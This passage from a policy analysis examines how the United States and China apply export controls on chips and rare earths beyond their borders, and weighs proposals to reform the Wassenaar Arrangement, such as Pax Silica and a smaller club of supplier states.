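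None of these connections depends on whose technology went into the product. The United States and its allies argued over precisely that in 1982.

### The pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s West European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The extended restrictions applied even to contracts these companies had already signed.

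The European Community protested that the measure violated international law. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state cannot gain authority over people abroad just because they possess something that came from that state. The British government used a 1980 statute to forbid companies to comply.

France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, which the United States had forbidden it to do. When the first of them left Le Havre in August, the United States cut the company off from American goods and know-how.

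The conflict reached a court in the Netherlands. Sensor Nederland, also a subsidiary of an American company, had stopped an order of seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, and its French customer sued. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The judge found that neither nationality nor effects in the United States justified the American rule, because Sensor was a Dutch company and the sale had no direct effect there.

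Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, after the allies agreed to study tighter common controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied being part of the agreement. No international court ruled on the measure, so the dispute is evidence of what governments thought the law was rather than a binding precedent. It also shows that allied resistance could make the rule too damaging to keep.

Allies have responded much more mildly to the chip controls. The Netherlands and Japan negotiated exemptions and wrote their own rules, and no ally has ordered its companies to ignore the American ones, though the Dutch government calls the reach of the proposed MATCH Act unacceptable. Allied governments may have objected less partly because they share some of the American concern about China, and partly because their companies depend more on American software and machines than the pipeline suppliers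 did.

### Arguments about control by origin

The best argument for control by origin is that foreign buyers consent to it. A foundry that buys an American machine or licenses American design software knows the conditions, often signs a contract accepting them, and can buy something else. If it breaks the conditions, BIS mostly responds by refusing further American supplies. A state is generally free to choose whom its companies supply. The United States can also point out that it has had such rules since 1959 and that many foreign companies comply.

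The objection is that the rule reaches people who never consented to it. The Singaporean distributor bought a finished chip from someone else. One essential American testing machine can be enough to bring a foundry's whole output under U.S. rules, although most of the work took place in Taiwan. Foundries also have little choice of supplier when American companies are the only source of some tools. Compliance may reflect fear of losing access to those tools, which would make it poor evidence that governments accept the rule as law.

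Another objection is practical. An advanced chip is made with materials, tools and designs from many countries. If each country claimed authority over the finished product, an exporter might need half a dozen licences for one sale, and any of those governments could stop it.

The American claim seems most defensible for goods made in the United States and resold abroad, or for a manufacturer that accepted the conditions directly. It is weakest for a later buyer of a foreign-made chip. In practice, BIS's influence depends more on how badly the buyer needs American products than on who has the better legal argument. China has drawn the same conclusion from its position as a supplier of rare earths.

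### China's export-control law

Until the early 2000s, Western governments saw China as a source of weapons technology for other states. China then built up its controls and in 2004 joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports. Its Export Control Law of 2020 brought separate rules for military, nuclear and dual-use goods under one statute. *China's New Export Control Regulations*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), notes that the law put national security first and moved non-proliferation duties to second place.

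Detailed regulations on dual-use items followed in October 2024. According to SIPRI, they made China's lists more like Wassenaar's. They also extended Chinese law abroad. Article 49 gives the commerce ministry discretion to apply the rules to foreign-made goods that contain specified Chinese items or were produced with specified Chinese technology, and to Chinese items resold from another country. Geopolitechs calls the provision China's version of the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules.

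China's export controls mostly cover materials, where its position is strongest. In July 2023 it announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after a large package of American chip controls, it banned sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond.

Even a licence requirement can hold up supplies. SIPRI reports that European importers complained in a 2025 survey about slow approvals, and that some objected to requests for photographs of their production lines.

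China sponsored United Nations resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that criticised "undue restrictions" on peaceful technology. Chinese officials see no contradiction between these resolutions and China's own controls, because they present those controls as protecting national security, as American officials say of theirs.

### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies together. China's commerce ministry responded ten days later with six announcements on rare earths (a group of metals used in powerful magnets), batteries, synthetic diamond and related technology, as the Chinese trade scholar Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*.

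One announcement required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for trade between two countries outside China. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes this as the ministry's first use of such authority. It covered three kinds of goods:

- magnets and sputtering targets (the blocks from which chipmakers deposit thin films) made abroad, if specified Chinese rare earths were at least 0.1 per cent of their value
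- specified rare earths produced anywhere with controlled Chinese technology
- specified rare earths from China that someone resold abroad

A Japanese company selling $10,000 worth of magnets to a German carmaker would have needed Beijing's permission if the magnets contained $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the usual American threshold of 25 per cent, a comparable shipment could contain up to $2,500 worth of controlled American parts without needing American permission.

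Under the rules, the ministry would review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the machines that produce these chips. It would do the same for AI research with potential military uses, and would normally refuse applications for foreign military users. China could therefore have delayed supplies to foundries and toolmakers in the countries that restrict its access to chips.

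These powers remain largely untested. The first two tests were due to apply from 1 December 2025. China suspended all six announcements on 7 November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, according to the American law firm Pillsbury. The United States suspended its ownership rule in the same month. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

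Beijing can thus restore both sets of restrictions early in 2027 without writing new rules. The threat gives Beijing influence in trade talks but also encourages buyers to find other sources. Geopolitechs argues that countries can rebuild a supply of materials more easily than catch up with American technology, so China's influence may fade sooner than America's.

### What China copied

The commerce ministry adapted most of its techniques from American rules.

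| American technique | Chinese counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis rule, usually 25% | 0.1% rule for magnets and sputtering targets | Far lower threshold, few products; suspended |
| Foreign direct product rule | Rule for rare earths produced abroad with Chinese technology | Depends on mining and refining know-how; suspended |
| Entity List | Export control list and Unreliable Entity List | The second can also stop imports and investment |
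| Unverified List, for buyers whose reliability BIS could not check | Watch list | Covers buyers that fail to cooperate with Chinese checks |
| 50% ownership rule | Presumed refusal for companies at least half-owned by a listed one | Seems to cover only some items; suspended |

Svetlicinii and Wen (2026), in *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items*, criticise the lack of clear thresholds for when Chinese law applies abroad, which makes it hard for foreign companies to tell which supply chains are safe. The American rules are longer and more exact, though BIS's secret letters create some of the same uncertainty.

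China has weakened its legal objection to these techniques by copying them. It can still argue that it is only responding to an unlawful American practice. But because it demands licences for Japanese magnets, it cannot easily maintain that a material's origin never justifies control abroad.

### European listings and the draft on AI

China uses its export controls to answer sanctions and arms sales as well as chip restrictions. On 24 July 2026 it put 14 EU entities on its export control list, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said this responded to the EU's Russia sanctions, which had named 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. In April China had listed seven other EU entities over arms sales to Taiwan.

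The July listing applies to foreigners too. A Swiss wholesaler, for instance, may not pass Chinese dual-use goods on to Rheinmetall. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but it also said it was responding to EU sanctions, which would make a security defence harder at the WTO.

The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026 is more closely related to AI. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a separate catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of designs for AI chips that stack or closely join several pieces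 of silicon. Chinese designers rely on such methods partly because they cannot get the densest chips.

AsiaOne reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models on computers abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States has since abandoned, similarly covered the unpublished weights of advanced models but not published ones. China would let foreigners use its models over the internet, while the United States has just limited Chinese companies' remote use of American chips.

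The public comment period closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the draft appeared, although the ministries have not issued a final version.

China has also restricted what its own companies buy. Since November 2025 it has told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and since December 2025 it has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (Chu, 2026). These requirements also raise a legal problem, because WTO rules generally forbid governments from favouring domestic goods over imports, except when buying for their own use.

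### A data centre under two legal orders

In April 2026 China's State Council, its central government, issued regulations against "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign states. Chu reports that Chinese state media named the effects of de minimis rules abroad among the possible targets. The test is whether a foreign state has an "appropriate" connection with the conduct it regulates, according to the translation in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026). In the regulations, China also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad on the same basis.

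Once Chinese officials identify a foreign measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help carry it out. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that a Chinese company harmed by someone's compliance can sue for compensation. If a foreign company takes part, the government can put it on a Malicious Entity List, freeze its assets in China, and stop its trade and investment there.

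A French data-centre operator could face conflicting obligations under these regulations and the American rule of November 2026. Suppose it rents 1,000 H100s to an AI company in Shenzhen under a three-year contract, and has a subsidiary with offices and bank accounts in Shanghai. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the American limit of 12 million. The operator applies for a licence, and BIS refuses.

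To comply with the American rule, the company has to withdraw at least 241 of the chips from its Chinese customer by 17 February 2027. If it does not, BIS can restrict its future purchases of American chips. But if China has identified the rule as improper by then, withdrawing the chips is illegal under Chinese law. The customer can sue the company in a Chinese court, and the Chinese government can freeze the company's Shanghai accounts.

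The operator has few good options. Chinese citizens and organisations can ask Beijing for permission to comply with a foreign measure. The Shanghai subsidiary, as a Chinese company, could apply, but its French parent apparently could not. The EU's 1996 law against complying with certain foreign sanctions covers listed American laws on countries such as Cuba and Iran, not the chip controls. The operator could let the contract expire and give a commercial reason for not renewing it, but a three-year contract may not end in time.

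Most data-centre operators would probably obey the United States, because they would soon lose customers without new Nvidia chips and many have little property in China. A carmaker or chemical company with large Chinese factories might choose differently. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at a Chinese firm, present the regulations as giving multinationals more clarity about such conflicts. The American firm Debevoise warns in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) that they expose multinationals to more conflicts. The regulations set out a procedure, but an operator still cannot satisfy both governments unless one grants an exemption.

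China has not publicly applied the regulations to the American chip rules, so the conflict over chips is still hypothetical. In the nearest real case, the commerce ministry ordered Chinese citizens and companies on 2 May 2026 not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. The order relied on older blocking rules, among other laws, and addressed only Chinese parties. A similar order on chips would put the most pressure on Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, which have to obey Chinese law while their parents depend on American technology.

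## Proposals to repair or replace the Wassenaar Arrangement

If the countries that supply AI chips and chip-making machines agreed on common controls, the United States would have less reason to regulate foreign companies directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot currently produce such an agreement because Russia can block new entries to its control lists, Taiwan is not a member, its mandate does not cover economic rivalry, and each member makes its own licensing decisions.

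The table compares the main proposals. Most exist only in outline, so some of the entries are inferences from who would take part.

| Design | Chip suppliers included | Purpose | Decisions | Licences | What members would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Wassenaar and wait | Most, not Taiwan | Military and terrorist risks | Consensus of 42 | Limited reporting | Continued use of the common lists |
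| Wassenaar without Russia | Most, not Taiwan | The same, unless members rewrite it | Probably consensus of 41 | Limited reporting | A way to adopt entries that Russia blocks |
| Small supplier regime | All the main ones, if Taiwan can take part | Members choose | Members choose | Joint policy possible | Influence over one another's sales |
| G7 | United States and Japan | Whatever leaders agree | Consensus of 7 | No common system | Political backing |
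| EU | The Netherlands | Security and human rights | Commission, after all 27 states accept | National | A joint position towards outside powers |
| Wassenaar with China | Adds China, not Taiwan | Military and terrorist risks | Consensus of 43 | Limited reporting, none on sales to China | Chinese controls on the same items |

### Keeping Wassenaar and waiting

Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI argue for keeping and repairing the existing regimes. They point out that rival proposals have gained little support, while the regimes have kept working. Wassenaar's meetings have been useful even when Russia blocked agreement, because members used them to discuss controls that they later adopted at home. Bromley and Maletta want the United States to take an active part again, and the EU and middle powers such as Australia to coordinate more closely.

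The U.S. licence exception for countries with equivalent controls fits this approach, since countries can use it without leaving Wassenaar. According to CSIS, experts see such exceptions as the future of export controls, and the current system already works as a "de facto multilateral regime". That description fits quantum computers much better than AI chips, which the exception does not cover.

Russia may not change its position for many years, and national lists can diverge in the meantime. The American and EU thresholds for AI chips already differ. Governments that wait also gain no new influence over one another's licences. But they keep a list that many non-members use, and they avoid a long negotiation that might fail.

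### Wassenaar without Russia

American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" at their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. CSIS reports that they considered excluding Russia or carrying on without its involvement, but reached no conclusion. Russia would have to consent to its own exclusion. To carry on without it, the other 41 members could agree on the blocked entries among themselves and keep the Arrangement for everything else.

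The EU and several other governments already coordinate controls without Russia informally, through parallel lists. A formal arrangement among the 41 other Wassenaar members could add a single agreed text, regular meetings and information sharing that excludes Russia. It could also help governments that can legally control only items agreed in a multilateral regime, if their lawyers accepted the group of 41 as such a regime.

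However, eight of the 41, including India, Türkiye and South Africa, have not adopted the contested controls. If decisions required all 41 to agree, any of these eight could block them, as Russia has. A group open only to willing states would avoid this problem, but it would differ little from the parallel lists. Neither version would bring in Taiwan or widen the mandate. "Minus one" would therefore be more useful for quantum computers and chip-making machines, where many members have already agreed on a text, than for an American policy of keeping a lead in AI.

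### A small regime of supplier states

CSIS reports that experts have suggested "mini-regimes" that resemble the G7 but include other important technology suppliers, such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Kevin Wolf, the former U.S. export-control official, has also argued for a new regime with a broader mandate. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues more narrowly that the United States should rally its partners to keep China from getting the machines its military ambitions depend on.

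For AI chips, the essential members would be the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Together they could restrict most of the world's supply of advanced chips, fast memory and the machines that make both. Five governments could agree on a new threshold much faster than 42, and could write a mandate that covers AI and technological competition. CSIS notes that a larger group would make negotiations harder but could help keep the controls from mainly benefiting American companies.

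The largest gain could be in licensing. Suppose Japan refuses to sell an etching machine to a plant in Shanghai, which then asks an American company for a similar one. Under Wassenaar's rules, the U.S. government could approve the sale without telling Japan, unless the machine was on the Sensitive List. Under CoCom's rules, Japan could have vetoed the sale. The Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological goods, has a compromise rule. Before approving a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused, a government must consult that member, but it then makes its own decision. A supplier regime with this rule would make it harder for members to undercut one another by accident.

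A small regime would be hard to reconcile with EU law. If the Netherlands were the only EU state in the new group, the group's decisions would not commit the other 26, so the European Commission could not use them to amend the EU list. The Dutch government would probably have to use its national list again, and goods could still leave through another EU country. Admitting all 27 states would avoid this problem, but the regime would no longer be small.

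### The G7 and the EU

The G7's leaders can discuss economic and security aims together, and secure supplies of strategic goods were high on the agenda of their June 2026 summit in France. SIPRI warned before the meeting that they might be tempted to answer China's export controls with similar ones. But South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are not members, although the EU takes part in G7 meetings. The G7 also has no dual-use list of its own. It could back a technical text politically, but officials would have to write and apply it elsewhere.

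The EU, unlike the G7, already has a binding list and a legal procedure for changing it. According to CSIS, the technology industry association Digital Europe wants expert groups on individual technologies and coordination with the United States to avoid unilateral restrictions. In April 2024, American and EU ministers reported some progress in aligning their licensing practices.

Even a more united EU could not control the AI-chip supply chain alone, because it has no equivalent of Nvidia, TSMC or SK Hynix. The EU could contribute most by negotiating with the other supplier countries as a single party, but its governments would first have to give up some control over export licences.

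### Admitting China

Sources disagree on whether China has applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI lists Wassenaar among three regimes to which China applied in the 2000s, and suggests that members review the pending applications. In 2026, a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied".

The newspaper's account seems more likely to be right. It confirms that China applied unsuccessfully to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. It also cites a 2015 report by the NGO Saferworld, which found a sense among Chinese policy elites that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the missile regime had admitted it. They would have had little reason to think so if China had already applied. However, the newspaper's source is anonymous and members keep their deliberations confidential, so a formal statement from the Arrangement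 or the Chinese government would be better evidence.

China has not joined the Arrangement but has had contact with it. Its foreign ministry counts five rounds of dialogue, the last in 2008, and its officials still attend briefings. China's own control list also includes some entries taken from Wassenaar's, including some on drones.

The main argument for admitting China is that it now makes many of the goods on the lists. Members' controls become less effective as Chinese companies sell substitutes, and foreign availability is one of the criteria for removing an item from them. If China joined and applied the same list entries, a buyer refused in Germany could not order the same goods from Shenzhen instead. SIPRI adds that small steps towards membership might encourage China to drop controls that go beyond the agreed lists, such as some on critical minerals. It also notes that India and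 Mexico were once sceptical of the regimes but later joined.

Opponents can point to China's record on proliferation, which stalled its applications to other regimes. According to the South China Morning Post, the United States and Japan might strongly oppose China's admission, partly because it would be a political victory for Beijing. The dispute predates the chip controls. In 2000 William Reinsch, then the U.S. official in charge of dual-use exports, told the Senate that some members wanted China to join and regarded it as "an important market, not a threat". He thought China had not yet met international norms on arms sales.

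Membership would also let China veto new entries and see members' notices about refused exports of sensitive items. Members would no longer have to report on sales to China, because their reporting duties cover only exports to non-members. China would still have no right to buy AI chips, since each government would keep making its own licensing decisions.

Admitting China could therefore help control goods that both sides want to keep from third countries, such as parts for armed drones. But it would make a shared control on AI chips even less likely, because China would have to agree to a list entry that other members wanted mainly as a basis for refusing sales to Chinese companies.

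### What Pax Silica requires

Pax Silica, a U.S. State Department initiative on AI supply chains, shows how much supplier governments have been willing to promise one another so far. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025. The United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its declaration on 12 December.

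*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, encourages partnerships in fields from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. Signatories intend to cooperate on investment security and against unfair trade practices, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. On protecting technology, they recognise only the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own rules. The declaration does not mention export controls or licences, and it has no control list, voting rule or procedure for signatories to consult one another about a sale.

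At launch, NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a more strongly worded version that referred to "countries or entities of concern" and to "coordinating" enforcement instead of cooperating on it. If this was an earlier draft, some governments probably asked for milder language before they signed.

Nothing in the signed text of the Pax Silica declaration supports its classification as an "export licensing requirement" in Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

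Many more signatories joined the Pax Silica declaration at a second summit in June 2026. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists the new signatories as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama, bringing the total to 24. Greece may have signed earlier, since a news report had already listed it in February. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on behalf of the EU.

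Other totals differ slightly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) cites Helberg's figure of 22, and *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* gives a figure of 35 members, but this seems to come from a separate statement on AI opportunities, which 35 countries signed.

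The June group and the earlier signatories listed by Startmag together include 13 Wassenaar members and every main chip-supplying government except Taiwan's. Pax Silica therefore has nearly the right membership for a supplier regime, plus several countries that matter more for minerals or shipping. Its purpose covers AI and economic rivalry, but it still has no common rule about exports.

Ten of the participants went somewhat further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the seven original signatories of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. According to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026), their definition of sensitive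 technology covers economic as well as military and intelligence risks, but the declaration creates no trade prohibitions or treaty obligations.

The working group on technology security could eventually draft a common list. Such a list would need the Netherlands, which licenses exports of ASML's machines. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within about a week, but a Chinese newspaper still counted only ten participants on 24 November.

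Signing the San Francisco Declaration has not protected participants from unilateral American controls. The day after Singapore signed it, the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule that requires a licence to send AI chips there.

Members may gain more from Pax Silica's practical projects. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a system for verifying where advanced American chips are and who is authorised to use them, according to Middle East AI News. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a State Department plan to spend up to $50 million on AI-assisted cargo checks, starting in Panama, and a planned $250 million fund for supply-chain investments. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the fund the government had spent or whether the cargo project had begun. Both the verification system and the cargo checks could reduce smuggling,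 which a shared control list does little to stop.

### Taiwan's place

Taiwan took part in the December 2025 summit as a guest and did not sign the declaration. On 27 January 2026, Taiwan and the United States signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles and promising close coordination with the signatories, according to *Lai: Taiwan-U.S. joint statement a boost to economic security* (Lin, 2026). The two sides are setting up working groups. Helberg has left open the possibility of Taiwan signing later.

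Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China opposes its membership of organisations for states. A new export-control regime could let Taiwan adopt its rules through a separate agreement. It could also call its members "economies", as the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC does so that Taiwan can belong.

A separate agreement could give Taiwan a copy of the control list, but Taiwan already follows Wassenaar's lists without a vote on them. In a chip regime, the other suppliers would also need Taiwanese officials to help set the thresholds that TSMC applies and to receive notices when another member refuses a customer. Without those notices, Taiwan might approve an order that South Korea had just refused to let Samsung fill.

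### Objections to a supplier club

China's foreign ministry objects to such groups, saying that countries should not form exclusive blocs over AI, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The article adds that excluding China would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of an important market. The State Department's fact sheet, quoted by Asia Times, says that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others". Asia Times nevertheless considers the declaration clearly aimed at China, although the declaration does not name the country.

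A supplier regime could define its controls in neutral terms and apply them to every non-member, as the EU does with its 500 series. That would help address the legal complaint about discrimination, but it would not persuade Beijing if members then approved most buyers and refused Chinese ones.

China could also retaliate against individual members. SIPRI reports that China used export controls against Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. Members of a supplier club could share supplies of critical minerals so that no country had to face the retaliation alone. Joint retaliation would be riskier, since it could start the cycle of restrictions that SIPRI warns about.

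Another objection is that a new club would weaken regimes that still work. According to SIPRI, controls adopted outside the regimes disrupt the regimes' shared work on evaluating technology, exchanging information and coordinating national rules. China's foreign ministry complained in 2022 that some countries were trying to turn the existing regimes into "a new COCOM", the South China Morning Post reports.

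Supporters can reply that Russia's veto already prevents Wassenaar from dealing with the most important new technologies. A club limited to those items would leave the other entries on the Wassenaar lists alone, and its members could keep submitting their texts in Vienna. This is a good answer as long as the club supplements Wassenaar. Replacing Wassenaar would be much more dangerous because many countries' laws rely on its lists, as CSIS points out.

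The objection that the United States is unreliable is harder to answer. In an article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, Pablo Chavez of CNAS criticises the United States for allowing sales of H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee while asking partners to coordinate their controls.

A regime could require members to consult one another before relaxing a shared control. Congress could also limit the president's freedom to approve sales. The defence bill before it in December 2026 would do this for the most powerful chips. Either measure would make it safer for allies to join. But the Trump administration has used chip controls as a bargaining tool with China, and having to consult allies first would make that harder.

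The other suppliers could start without the United States by coordinating their controls on memory and lithography machines. But they would have no influence over sales by Nvidia or American toolmakers, and their own companies could lose Chinese orders to American competitors.
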